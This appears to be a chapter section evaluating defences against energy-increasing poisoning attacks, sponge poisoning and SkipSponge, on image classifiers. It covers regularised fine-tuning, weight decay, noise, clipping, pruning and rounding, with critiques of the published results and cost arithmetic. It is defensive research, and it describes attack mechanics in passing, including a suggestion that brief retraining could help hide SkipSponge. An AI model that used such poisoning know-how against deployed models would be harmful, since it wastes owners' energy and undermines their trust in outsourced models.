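A buyer who finds that a model uses too much energy can reject it, replace it with a trusted copy or try to repair it. One way to repair it is fine-tuning (further training) with a regulariser, an added penalty meant to restore the zeros in the model's activations. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned attacked models with a penalty on active neurons. This removed most or all of the added energy in four of six models but took as many passes through the data as the original training. Te Lintelo and colleagues instead used weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and it lowered energy use only where it also lowered accuracy.

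### Reversing the attack's objective

Sponge poisoning subtracts a smooth count of active neurons from the training loss. For the repair, Cinà and colleagues add the count instead:

minimise Σ L(x, y, w) + λ · Σ E(x, w)

The defender fine-tunes the poisoned model to label images correctly with fewer active neurons. The regularisation weight λ sets how much accuracy the defender risks for more zero activations.

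The repair is easier than the attack in one respect, because it works on positive activations, where the smooth count always has a slope. The count has no slope at exactly zero, so the attack can raise zero activations only indirectly. However, Cinà and colleagues warn in their appendix that cutting energy use severely can leave neurons inactive. A neuron that outputs zero for every image gets no training signal through ReLU, so further training may not bring it back.

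The constant σ in the smooth count determines which activations the penalty affects. For an activation of 0.1, the slope is about 1.65 when σ = 0.001 but only 0.002 when σ = 10⁻⁶. A larger σ therefore affects medium-sized activations as well as tiny ones, which fits the finding that high values of σ set more activations to zero. Training became unstable when σ was very small, as it did in the attack.

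For each combination of network and dataset, Cinà and colleagues repaired the poisoned model that used the most energy. They fine-tuned it for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), as many as in the original training. The last column shows the percentage of the attack's added energy that the repair removed. A value above 100% means the repaired model uses less energy than the clean one.

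| Dataset | Network | Accuracy: clean, attacked, repaired | Energy ratio: clean, attacked, repaired | Added energy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.3%, 90.9%, 90.4% | 0.749, 0.922, 0.770 | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 88.0%, 87.9%, 85.5% | 0.689, 0.894, 0.713 | 88% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.7%, 92.9%, 92.7% | 0.767, 0.967, 0.858 | 55% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 93.3%, 93.2%, 90.3% | 0.708, 0.956, 0.912 | 18% |
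| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 76.2%, 78.1%, 78.0% | 0.673, 0.978, 0.564 | 136% |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 77.1%, 79.7%, 78.7% | 0.627, 0.984, 0.555 | 120% |

ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is a fairly typical success. The repair brought its energy use to within 3% of the clean model's and lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point. The repair failed for VGG-16 on GTSRB. Its energy use fell by less than 5%, and it misread 9.7% of the traffic signs instead of 6.8%. Both CelebA models ended up with more zeros than the clean ones but were still more accurate.

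Differences in λ may explain part of this spread. On CelebA, the attack and the repair both used 2.5. On CIFAR-10, the attack used 2.5 and the repair used 1. On GTSRB, the attack used 5 for ResNet-18 and 10 for VGG-16, while the repair used 1 for both. The repair removed a smaller share of the added energy when its λ was lower relative to the attack's. VGG-16 on GTSRB had the lowest relative λ and the smallest share removed.

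This pattern is based on three datasets that also differ in other ways, so it could be a coincidence. A higher λ might not have been usable on traffic signs either. Cinà and colleagues chose settings that kept accuracy high, and report that large values of λ produced models that were more efficient than normally trained ones but too inaccurate to be useful.

The experiments did not include fine-tuning the poisoned models for 100 epochs without the penalty, so we cannot tell how much of the repair comes from the penalty rather than ordinary training. They also did not include fine-tuning the clean models with the penalty, so the CelebA results might mean only that the penalty saves energy on any model trained on those photographs, attacked or not.

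### Is sponge poisoning irreversible?

Cinà and colleagues conclude that their attack is irreversible unless the victim completely retrains the model, and that throwing the model away would be cheaper. "Irreversible" seems the wrong word, because two of the repaired models in their table end up better than the clean ones. Their argument is really about cost. The repair took 100 epochs, as many as training a new model, and a victim who outsourced the training presumably could not afford it in the first place.

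The results for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB support the advice to throw the model away. In all four cases, the clean model was more accurate than the repaired one and used less energy, so a victim with enough computing power for 100 epochs would do better to train a new model. The two CelebA cases favour the repair, but the comparison is unfair because the clean models were trained without a penalty on active neurons. A new model trained with that penalty from the start might have done just as well.

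It is much less clear whether the repair needs 100 epochs. The appendix gives a starting learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) of 0.025 and a decay of 0.95. If the rate falls by 5% after every epoch, as is usual with such schedules, the first 45 epochs account for about 90% of the total step size and the last 50 for only 7%. The later epochs may still be useful, since small final steps often improve accuracy, but a faster decay could plausibly get most of the benefit in far fewer epochs.

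Cinà and colleagues also write that they chose the settings in their table partly because these reached low energy use and high accuracy in fewer epochs. Some runs apparently reached both well before they ended.

They add that a model fine-tuned for only a few epochs will use more energy or be less accurate than a clean one. Matching a clean model on both measures is a demanding standard, and four of their six models fail to meet it even after 100 epochs. An owner paying for 20% more energy than necessary might still be happy to halve the excess.

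A defender could also apply the penalty to more of the training images. Cinà and colleagues applied it to only 5%, according to their appendix, as in the weaker version of the attack. An attacker may be limited to a small share because they control only some of the updates, but a defender who runs the whole training can use every image. This might not help much, since raising the share from 5% to 15% made little difference to the attack. In a batch of 512 images, 5% is already about 26, which may be enough to indicate the direction of the update.

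Later papers have repeated the conclusion about cost without new measurements. Te Lintelo and colleagues cite it as a reason to look for cheaper defences, and in 2026 Gu and colleagues still described repair by fine-tuning as prohibitively costly for most users. Both rely on the same six repairs, all of which used the same epoch budget.

### Why does weight decay damage accuracy?

Te Lintelo and colleagues tested fine-tuning with weight decay against both SkipSponge and sponge poisoning. They fine-tuned models for 5% of the original number of epochs. They reasoned that both attacks raise parameter values and that a penalty on large values should lower them again.

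Some settings of regularised fine-tuning removed the added energy use completely, but accuracy fell whenever energy use did. The results show this for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the other models tested reportedly followed the same pattern.

The reason becomes clearer from a single training step. Leaving out momentum (a common method that carries part of each step over into the next), the step is

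w ← (1 − η·d)·w − η·∇L

where η is the learning rate, d is the weight-decay factor and ∇L is the slope of the ordinary loss. The first term shrinks every parameter by the same percentage, whether or not an attacker has touched it. The second term restores the parameters that the network needs for correct answers.

Te Lintelo and colleagues tried six factors between 10⁻⁸ and 1. The table shows how much of a parameter would remain after five epochs on CIFAR-10 if the second term had no effect. It assumes 98 steps per epoch and a constant learning rate of 0.1, the value from their original training on this dataset. Momentum would speed up the shrinkage.

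| Factor d | Strength relative to the original training (0.0005) | Parameter left after 490 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000× | practically nothing |
| 0.1 | 200× | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 20× | 61% |
| 0.001 | 2× | 95% |
| 0.00001 | 1/50 | 99.95% |
| 0.00000001 | 1/50,000 | practically everything |

The two smallest factors are far weaker than the weight decay under which sponge poisoning succeeded, so there was little reason to expect them to undo it. The two largest would erase most of the network unless training on the ordinary loss rebuilt it within five epochs. Te Lintelo and colleagues similarly explain that weight decay changes all parameters, including those in layers the attack did not affect, by too much for the model to recover in the time available.

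Weight decay is also badly aimed. In a layer with batch normalisation, if ε is negligible and γ is positive, a value survives ReLU when

(x − μ)/√v > −β/γ.

Halving the convolution's weights halves x, μ and √v once the network has updated its stored statistics, so the left side doesn't change. Halving both β and γ doesn't change the right side either. Shrinking all parameters by the same percentage therefore creates no zeros in such a layer. The number of zeros changes only because the ordinary loss restores some parameters more than others.

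Suppose the loss holds γ at 1 while weight decay halves the shifts β. Take two channels with normally distributed values, the first with β = +1 and the second with β = −1. Initially, 84% of the values in the first channel and 16% in the second are positive, an average of 50%. When the shifts shrink to +0.5 and −0.5, the shares become 69% and 31%, and the average is still 50%. A penalty on active neurons would instead push both shifts down. If it lowered the original shifts by 0.5 each, to +0.5 and −1.5, the shares would be 69% and 7%, an average of 38%.

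In a heavily poisoned layer, nearly all the shifts may be positive, in which case weight decay would make fewer neurons active. But under the same assumptions, it could only bring the share of active neurons down towards 50%, and it would also weaken useful negative shifts.

In the test, a factor of 1 oddly raised the energy use of sponge-poisoned models trained on CIFAR-10 even further, while their accuracy collapsed. Te Lintelo and colleagues do not explain this, but batch normalisation may be the reason. If the convolution's weights become tiny, v becomes smaller than ε, the constant that prevents division by zero. The normalised values then shrink towards zero, and whether a neuron is active depends only on the sign of β. A channel with a positive β would be active at every position of every image. With the learning rate assumed above, this could happen within the first epoch.

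These results do not rule out a short repair, because the two groups' experiments differed in both the penalty and the number of epochs. Cinà and colleagues ran the well-aimed penalty for 100 epochs, while te Lintelo and colleagues ran the badly aimed one for about a twentieth of that. The obvious next experiment is to run the reversed objective for five epochs on models attacked by each method. This would be more likely to work against SkipSponge, because that attack changes only biases in an already well-trained network. Pruning those biases before a brief fine-tuning is a different defence, which has been tested separately.

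### How many classifications repay the repair?

A repair uses energy once and saves a little on every later classification. Fine-tuning ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 100 epochs means processing 5 million images. Training on an image takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one to compute the answer and roughly two to work out how each parameter should change. The whole repair therefore takes about as much computation as 15 million forward passes. The penalty adds at most 5%, which this estimate ignores.

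The repair lowered the energy ratio from 0.922 to 0.770, a saving of 16.5% per classification. If a pass during training uses as much energy as a classification by the attacked model, the repair pays for itself after 15 million / 0.165, or about 91 million classifications. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Dataset | Network | Cost of the repair (passes) | Saving per classification | Classifications to break even |
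|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 15.0 million | 16.5% | 91 million |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 15.0 million | 20.2% | 74 million |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 11.8 million | 11.3% | 104 million |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 11.8 million | 4.6% | 256 million |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 48.8 million | 42.3% | 115 million |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 48.8 million | 43.6% | 112 million |

A camera that classifies 30 frames per second would reach the break-even point of 91 million classifications after 35 days. A phone that classifies 100 pictures a day would need about 2,500 years. But the owner has to repair the model only once for every copy to benefit, so 100,000 such phones would together break even after nine days.

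The assumption of equal energy per pass favours the repair, because training normally runs on a graphics processor, which may use much more energy per pass than an efficient chip with zero-skipping. If it uses ten times as much, the break-even point for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rises to about 910 million classifications. The savings are also simulated, and the repair would save no energy on a chip that does not skip zero activations.

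The absolute amounts of energy are small. At 50 millijoules per pass, close to the simulated figure for ResNet-18 on larger images, 15 million passes use 750 kilojoules, or about 0.2 kilowatt-hours. Even ten times that much electricity would cost well under a dollar in most places, so the repair seems affordable for networks of this size. A single modern graphics card could probably do it in about an hour.

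Fine-tuning uses more energy as the model and dataset grow. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 100 epochs would take 384 million passes, and a saving of 16.5% per classification would offset them only after 2.3 billion classifications. A larger model uses more energy per pass but also saves more per classification, so model size alone does not change the break-even point.

Training a new ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 would save as much energy as the training used after about 80 million classifications, slightly sooner than fine-tuning would. It takes the same 100 epochs but lowers the energy ratio to 0.749, and the new model is also more accurate.

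A shorter repair could make up for the energy it uses much earlier, even if it worked less well. Five epochs take 750,000 passes. If they recovered only a third of the saving, or 5.5% per classification, the repair would have saved as much energy as it used after about 14 million classifications.

The owner can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Each epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 150,000 passes. If the owner expects the model to perform another 100 million classifications, an extra epoch is worthwhile only if it lowers energy use per classification by more than 0.15% of the attacked model's level. The owner could measure energy use and accuracy after every epoch and stop when the energy saving falls below that threshold. The calculation leaves out lost accuracy, which may matter far more than electricity if the model classifies traffic signs.

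### Who has the data and the hardware?

A victim who outsourced the training because they lacked the hardware still has the data to repair the model. They could rent computing power and run the repair themselves. If they outsource it to another company instead, they have to trust that company too, because it could add the attack's penalty during the repair.

Someone who downloads a model altered by SkipSponge, by contrast, can easily rent a graphics card to repair it, but the original training images may be private. Fine-tuning on a small substitute collection could make the model worse at everything those images don't cover. If the original publisher still offers the clean file, downloading it again is much easier than repairing the altered one. A company whose own employee altered the model can likewise avoid repairing it by restoring a backup, if it kept one.

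Fine-tuning on a few thousand images can change a network's sparsity, at least slightly. When Müller and Quiring fine-tuned ResNet-18 on flat photographs, without a penalty on active neurons, the negative zero thresholds in batch normalisation rose slightly. The same number of randomly chosen photographs did not increase sparsity, so the improvement came from adapting the network to one kind of picture. This might help an owner whose camera always films the sky, but it is only weak evidence that fine-tuning can remove an attack that affects every kind of input.

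Regularised fine-tuning on clean images may also fail to remove an energy backdoor. The attack by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues already penalises active neurons on clean images, so a defender who does the same repeats part of the attacker's objective. Fine-tuning might still disturb the backdoor, because clean and triggered images pass through the same neurons, but nobody appears to have tried it. The trigger added so little energy in Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' experiments that losing half a point of accuracy to remove the backdoor would not be worthwhile.

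An attacker who expects a repair could try to tie the extra activity to features that the network needs during training, so that removing it lowers accuracy. Cinà and colleagues did not design their attack to survive a repair, so their results show what fine-tuning can do against an attacker who does not expect it.

### Penalties from efficiency research

Engineers were penalising activations to save energy before anyone published work on sponge poisoning. These penalties are useful to a defender because they do not require proof of an attack. The owner of any model with ReLU could apply one, and if the model were poisoned, the penalty might remove some of the extra activity along with the ordinary waste.

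Georgiadis (2018), in *Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks via Activation Map Compression*, fine-tuned trained networks with the sum of all activations added to the loss. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so this sum is their L1 norm. Each layer can have its own penalty weight, which is useful because the early layers have the most activations and often few zeros, and SkipSponge has most of its effect there. The table shows the share of non-zero activations and the accuracy before and after fine-tuning. For three networks, Georgiadis also produced a sparser variant.

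| Network and dataset | Active share, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 53.7% → 23.2% | 98.5% → 98.5% |
| MobileNet-V1, CIFAR-10 | 47.4% → 29.5% | 89.2% → 89.7% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 53.8% → 33.7% | 75.8% → 76.1% |
| Inception-V3, sparser variant | 53.8% → 25.3% | 75.8% → 68.9% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 60.6% → 49.5% | 69.6% → 69.9% |
| ResNet-18, sparser variant | 60.6% → 34.3% | 69.6% → 68.6% |
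| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 57.4% → 46.9% | 73.3% → 74.0% |
| ResNet-34, sparser variant | 57.4% → 29.6% | 73.3% → 67.7% |

Up to a point, the extra zeros do not reduce accuracy. Beyond that point, the loss varies a lot between models. ResNet-18 lost one point with 43% fewer active neurons, but ResNet-34 lost more than five. Georgiadis also lists speed-ups of 1.2 to 2.3 times. These are exactly the ratios of the active shares before and after fine-tuning, so they show the work a perfect zero-skipping chip would avoid, not the measured speed of a real one.

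The L1 penalty pushes every positive activation down with the same force, whereas the smooth count acts mainly on very small ones. An attacker therefore cannot escape a repair that uses L1 by making the unwanted activations a little larger, but L1 also weakens the strong activations on which the network's answers probably depend.

Yu and Tian (2024), in *Dual sparse training framework*, used a penalty between these two, the transformed ℓ1. For a positive activation φ, its usual form is

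(a + 1)·φ / (a + φ)

where a is a positive constant. Like the smooth count, it levels off for large activations. Unlike the smooth count, its slope does not fade as φ approaches zero, so it keeps pushing until the activation is gone. Yu and Tian report over 20% more activation sparsity on most of the models they tried, without loss of accuracy, and they combined the method with pruning of the weights.

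Both methods look like reasonable candidates for repairing a poisoned model, but no published work appears to have tested either against an energy-increasing attack. Georgiadis started from clean networks with 47% to 61% of their neurons active. Some layers of a sponge-poisoned network have more than 99% active, and it is unclear whether the same penalty would reduce that share as easily.

A third method, the thresholded ReLU, has been tested against an attack, with a discouraging result. It outputs zero for everything below a small positive value, instead of only for negative numbers, and needs no retraining. Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020), in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, tested it against pictures altered slightly to reduce the number of zero activations while keeping the label the network originally gave. On four networks, the attack cut activation sparsity by a factor of 1.16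 to 1.82 and made a zero-skipping accelerator take 1.12 to 1.59 times as long. They report energy multiplied by time, which rose by a factor of 1.18 to 1.99. If the extremes belong to the same networks, energy alone rose by about 5% to 25%, more than the 3% that Shumailov and colleagues found for image classifiers.

Neither thresholding nor rounding the input to fewer levels could restore the lost sparsity without reducing accuracy. Raising the threshold removes useful small activations along with those the attacker has created. Thresholding might work better against sponge poisoning, which favours barely positive activations, but an attacker who knew about the threshold could keep activations above it. Te Lintelo and colleagues suggest testing their attack on activation functions that produce more zeros than ReLU, which would help to settle this.

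Fine-tuning can also make a model resist hostile inputs. Gu and colleagues describe a defence for versions of the language model BERT that stop computing early on easy text. An attack had raised the average stopping point to layer 11.49. Fine-tuning on sentences with about a fifth of the words swapped or replaced lowered it to between 6.1 and 6.4, about the same as for ordinary text, but accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

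A model with more zeros also leaves room for a later attack to raise its energy use by a larger percentage. The repaired VGG-16 on CelebA has an energy ratio of 0.555, so an attacker who removed every zero could raise its energy use by 80%, compared with 59% for the clean model. In both cases, energy use could not exceed the level without zero-skipping. But an owner who chose a smaller battery because of the savings would depend on them more, and would have to protect the repaired file from later changes.

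## Do pruning, noise and clipping remove the attack?

A defender can also edit a suspicious model's parameters by adding random noise to them, limiting the largest ones or setting some to zero. This takes far less computation than the 100 epochs of fine-tuning that Cinà and colleagues used to repair models. Te Lintelo and colleagues tried such edits against SkipSponge and sponge poisoning. In image classifiers, editing the convolution weights barely changed energy use. Editing the biases weakened SkipSponge in most cases but did little against sponge poisoning.

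### What the methods do to a parameter

To add noise, the defender adds to each parameter a random number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Clipping narrows the range of values in a layer. If the weights run from −0.5 to 0.8 and the defender halves both limits, to −0.25 and 0.4, a weight of 0.7 becomes 0.4, a weight of −0.3 becomes −0.25, and weights already within the new limits stay the same. Pruning sets selected parameters to zero. Fine-pruning follows this with a short round of training to recover lost accuracy.

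Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning in 2018 as a defence against backdoors that make a model give wrong answers. Such methods may also work against energy attacks, because both kinds of attack change parameters that have little effect on the answers to ordinary inputs. Te Lintelo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that networks tolerate random noise in their parameters, while backdoors made through small parameter changes do not. If energy attacks were equally fragile, a defender could add enough noise to disable the attack while keeping the classifier usable.

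The comparison is flawed in two ways. Standard fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs, because a backdoor tends to use them for its trigger. SkipSponge and sponge poisoning make neurons more active on ordinary inputs, so removing the least active neurons would leave those neurons in place. Standard fine-pruning also prunes the last convolutional layer, while most of SkipSponge's extra energy use comes from the first few layers.

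For this second reason, te Lintelo and colleagues did not test standard fine-pruning. Gu and colleagues write that SkipSponge survives fine-pruning unless the defender adapts the pruning to the altered biases, but the evidence covers only the adapted version, and even that version often failed to remove the attack.

### Why noise on the weights cancels out

Noise on a convolution's weights raises the sums in some channels and lowers them in others, but it does not change a bias that SkipSponge has raised. If the values before ReLU in two channels have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of +1 in the first channel and −1 in the second, about 84% of the values in the first and 16% in the second are positive.

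Suppose the noise shifts each channel up or down by 0.5 with equal probability. The share in the first channel becomes 93% or 69%, an average of 81%. The share in the second becomes 31% or 7%, an average of 19%. The overall average is still 50%.

The example also implies that noise should add a little activity to a network whose channels are mostly quiet and remove a little from one whose channels are mostly active. The results tend to fit this. Noise on the weights raised energy use in four of the eight classifiers altered by SkipSponge and lowered it in two. In the sponge-poisoned classifiers, where far more neurons are active, it lowered energy use in six and raised it in one. The changes are so small (0.4 percentage points at most) that this pattern could be due to chance.

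A defender who knows how SkipSponge works can restrict pruning, noise and clipping to changes that lower biases. Te Lintelo and colleagues call this person an adaptive defender, and adapted each method to the biases in the layers that feed into ReLU. The noise is always negative, and clipping limits only positive biases. Pruning also affects only positive biases, since setting a negative bias to zero would raise it and make the neuron more active.

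### How much energy did noise and clipping remove?

In each test, te Lintelo and colleagues increased the noise or tightened the limit until accuracy fell by 5%. Because noise is random, they added it five times at each strength and averaged the results. The table shows how much more energy the SkipSponge models used than clean ones, before and after each defence. A negative number means the SkipSponge model used less energy than the clean one.

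| Dataset | Network | Before defence | Noise on weights | Clipped weights | Negative noise on biases | Clipped biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG-16 | 11.8% | 11.9% | 12.9% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.8% | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0.8% | −0.1% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 6.5% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
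| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 3.6% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 2.0% | −1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

(For ResNet-18 on MNIST, the test of noise on weights started from 6.5%, not 6.7%.)

In seven of the eight models, negative noise on the biases removed between 31% and 90% of the energy SkipSponge had added. The exception was VGG-16 on MNIST, the classifier in which SkipSponge had added the most energy.

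Clipping the biases was less predictable, removing all the added energy from two models but less than a tenth from four others. One likely reason is that SkipSponge starts with the channels that have the lowest average values, where a bias can stay negative even after the attack raises it. For example, in a channel with γ = 1 and normally distributed values, raising the bias from −1.5 to −0.5 increases the share of active neurons from about 7% to 31%. Clipping limits only positive biases, so it leaves this one unchanged, whereas negative noise lowers every bias.

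These gains may not justify the lost accuracy. SkipSponge had already reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 87%. The noise could remove another five points, leaving about 82%, while cutting the energy increase from 3.0% to 0.8%. An owner would rarely give up five points of accuracy to save about 2% of the energy. The published tables for noise and clipping give only energy figures, so the exact accuracy loss in each case is unknown.

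The experiments also didn't include a test on clean models. Lowering biases creates zeros in any ReLU network, attacked or not, and the two negative numbers in the table show that clipping did more than reverse the attack. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the saving comes from undoing the attack and how much comes from extra sparsity that reduces accuracy.

### Why does sponge poisoning resist?

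No form of noise or clipping lowered the energy increase by more than 0.7 percentage points on any of the six sponge-poisoned classifiers trained on colour images. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the increase was 32.6% before any defence, 32.4% after noise on the weights and 32.3% after negative noise on the biases. The same negative noise removed nine-tenths of SkipSponge's effect on that network.

Te Lintelo and colleagues explain that sponge poisoning changes all of a model's parameters, so a defender would have to make many more changes, in more layers, to reverse it. This is plausible, but the result is still a little surprising because sponge poisoning favours activations barely above zero, and lowering them slightly should turn many of them back into zeros.

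The need to preserve accuracy may limit what a defender can do. SkipSponge undoes any change that lowers accuracy too much, so the biases it leaves raised hardly affect the network's answers, and a defender can lower them again with little loss of accuracy. A sponge-poisoned network learns its task with the extra neurons active, and its later layers may come to depend on them. If so, the noise would reach the 5% limit before silencing many neurons. Te Lintelo and colleagues do not report how much noise each model tolerated, a figure that would help test this explanation.

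The MNIST digit classifiers are an exception. Clipping biases cut the energy increase from 8.9% to 0.1% on the sponge-poisoned VGG-16 and from 6.4% to 4.1% on ResNet-18. The VGG-16 result contradicts the paper's general statement that sponge-poisoned classifiers resist the adapted defences, but the paper does not discuss it.

Editing weights sometimes weakened the attack more than editing biases did. In the two autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10, clipping the convolutional weights reduced SkipSponge's added energy from 9.6% to 8.0% in one and from 8.7% to 5.6% in the other, while clipping the biases reduced it only to 8.7% and 7.5%, respectively.

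### Fine-pruning

For the adapted fine-pruning, te Lintelo and colleagues kept setting positive biases to zero until accuracy fell by 5%, then retrained the model for 5% of the original number of epochs.

Pruning a bias to zero does not restore its original value. For example, if SkipSponge raises a channel's shift β from −1 to +0.5, the share of active neurons rises from about 16% to 69%, and pruning lowers it only to 50%. Any further reduction has to come from retraining, but the ordinary loss does not reward having fewer active neurons. The table gives the accuracy and the energy increase before and after pruning and retraining.

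| Dataset | Network | SkipSponge: accuracy | SkipSponge: energy increase | Sponge poisoning: accuracy | Sponge poisoning: energy increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG-16 | 94% → 98% | 11.8% → 11.9% | 97% → 98% | 8.9% → 7.8% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 94% → 98% | 6.7% → 4.5% | 98% → 99% | 6.4% → 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 86% → 90% | 4.0% → 1.9% | 89% → 75% | 32.6% → 31.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87% → 91% | 3.0% → 0.8% | 91% → 91% | 22.6% → 22.7% |
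| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 83% → 85% | 6.5% → 4.9% | 74% → 51% | 25.8% → 25.8% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 88% → 93% | 3.6% → 3.8% | 92% → 92% | 13.6% → 12.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 55% → 55% | 3.3% → 2.9% | 44% → 52% | 38.6% → 37.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 52% → 56% | 1.4% → 1.3% | 54% → 54% | 24.8% → 25.3% |

Some starting accuracies for VGG-16 differ from those in the paper's main comparison of the two attacks, and the journal version did not correct the discrepancies. On CIFAR-10, the main comparison lists 89% for SkipSponge and 86% for sponge poisoning. The figures here are the reverse, so the two values are probably swapped in one of the tables. On Tiny ImageNet, the main comparison lists 50% after SkipSponge, compared with 55% here. The energy figures agree. Fine-pruning the SkipSponge model on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by four points if the figures here are right, or by one point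 if the main comparison is right.

Fine-pruning succeeded most clearly on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, where it removed almost three-quarters of SkipSponge's added energy and brought accuracy to within one point of the clean model's. Unlike noise and clipping, it repaired both energy use and accuracy. Here too, there was no control in which the same models were fine-tuned without being pruned first.

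In two other cases, fine-pruning helped hide the attack. ResNet-18 on GTSRB returned to the clean model's 93% accuracy but still used 3.8% more energy, and VGG-16 on MNIST came within a point of its clean accuracy but used 11.9% more. SkipSponge's most obvious flaw is the loss of about five points of accuracy, which a brief round of ordinary training can evidently repair without removing the extra activity. An attacker could run that training before handing over the model. Te Lintelo and colleagues did not try this, but their results suggest it would make SkipSponge considerably harder to notice.

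Against sponge poisoning, fine-pruning removed at most 1.1 percentage points of added energy from any classifier, and it badly damaged two of them. The accuracy of VGG-16 on GTSRB fell from 74% to 51%. Pruning was supposed to stop at a 5% loss of accuracy, so most of the damage must have come from the retraining, which was meant to restore accuracy. A learning rate too high for a trained network could cause this, but the paper does not give the rate used for retraining. Fine-pruning does not always cause such damage, since it raised the accuracy of the sponge-poisoned VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet by eight percentage points.

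### Spoiled pictures

Fine-pruning worked better at reducing the face-editing network's energy use, but it degraded the pictures. For changing apparent age, it cut SkipSponge's added energy from 4.8% to 1.3%, while similarity to the clean model's pictures fell from 95% to 84%. For turning hair black, it cut the added energy from 5.3% to 1.2%, and similarity fell to 80%. Te Lintelo and colleagues show that pictures with similarity of 80% or less are visibly blurred, with oversaturated backgrounds. They conclude that a defender can't easily remove SkipSponge's added energy from this network without visible damage to the pictures.

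Their clipping results are evidence against this. Clipping the same network's biases reduced its energy use to about 2% below the clean model's for both tasks. If the usual stopping rule applied, similarity fell by only about five points, to around 90%. It is also unclear whether 84% is low enough to matter, since the sponge-poisoned face generator had the same score and the paper presents its pictures as mostly free of noticeable defects.

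The autoencoders kept their quality better but also kept more of the added energy. SkipSponge's largest energy increase was 13.1%, for an autoencoder trained on digits. Fine-pruning reduced this to 10.2%, and similarity rose by a point.

### Does the defender need to know which attack it was?

A repair that targets biases works only if the attack depends on them. This is a serious limitation for a buyer whose model uses too much energy, because the buyer can't tell from a high energy ratio which attack produced it.

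The buyer can still try the repair and measure its effect on energy use and accuracy. Noise and clipping need no training, only forward passes through a copy of the model. Testing 20 clipping strengths on 10,000 images takes 200,000 forward passes, while 100 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 takes the equivalent of about 15 million. If energy use falls sharply and accuracy holds, the buyer can keep the edited copy. If energy use doesn't change, the buyer can try a longer repair or reject the model.

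A fall in energy use would not prove that anyone had attacked the model, because lowering biases can also save energy in a clean one. An owner who only wants the model to use less energy may not care whether it was attacked. The test is most useful to someone without a trusted copy of the original.

### Pruning on wearable sensors

The strongest result for pruning comes from models for wearable sensors, not image classification. Gu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which pruning cut the energy overhead of sponge poisoning from about 4 times to about 1.3 times, with some loss of accuracy.

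Removing just 10% of the neurons markedly lowered energy use and running time, with similar accuracy. Removing individual weights gave a shorter running time and higher accuracy than removing whole neurons.

A fourfold overhead is far more than the loss of zeros could cause in the simulator studies, because it would require a clean energy ratio of 0.25 or less, and the lowest that Cinà and colleagues measured was 0.627.

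The difference probably comes from how the studies measured energy use. The sensor study used CodeCarbon, which estimates the electricity use of the computer it runs on. That estimate can include background activity and depends on how long the program runs, neither of which affects the simulator's estimates. An ordinary processor also gains little from scattered zero activations, so lost sparsity probably doesn't explain the increase.

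The models were so small that some CodeCarbon readings came out as zero, especially after heavy pruning. When two readings are close to the smallest value CodeCarbon can record, measurement error alone can make the ratio between them large. If the true values are 2 and 3 units and each reading can be off by 1, the true ratio is 1.5 but the measured ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 4.

The advantage of removing weights over removing neurons is odd for a similar reason. Removing a neuron makes the next calculation smaller on any computer, but setting scattered weights to zero saves time only with software or hardware that skips them. If the experiments used standard dense routines, removing neurons should have saved more time.

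Pruning also reduced the energy use of clean models in the study, so a test of whether it removes the attack should compare pruned attacked models with pruned clean ones. Suppose a clean model uses 100 units of energy and an attacked one 130, and pruning halves both. The attacked model now uses 65 units, which is less than the original clean model used, but the attack still adds 30% to the 50 units a pruned clean model would use. The overall reduction may be good enough for the owner of a battery-powered sensor, and pruning requires no knowledge of how the attacker worked.

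### Would rounding the parameters help?

Engineers often store a model's parameters as 8-bit integers, but this rounding is unlikely to undo SkipSponge. If a layer's biases range from −3 to 3, the 256 available levels are about 0.024 apart, so rounding changes a bias by at most 0.012. SkipSponge normally raises a bias in steps of half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1, each step is 0.5, about 40 times the largest rounding error. Many systems also store biases at higher precision than weights, which makes the error even smaller.

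Rounding the activations could turn some of sponge poisoning's barely positive values back into zeros, but nobody appears to have measured this as a defence. Gu and colleagues' 2026 survey lists no such test. In Paul and Kourtellis's phone study, poisoned models still ran more slowly on average after conversion to integers. This suggests that rounding is not enough, but the evidence is indirect because they did not count the remaining zeros.

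### Could an attacker get around these repairs?

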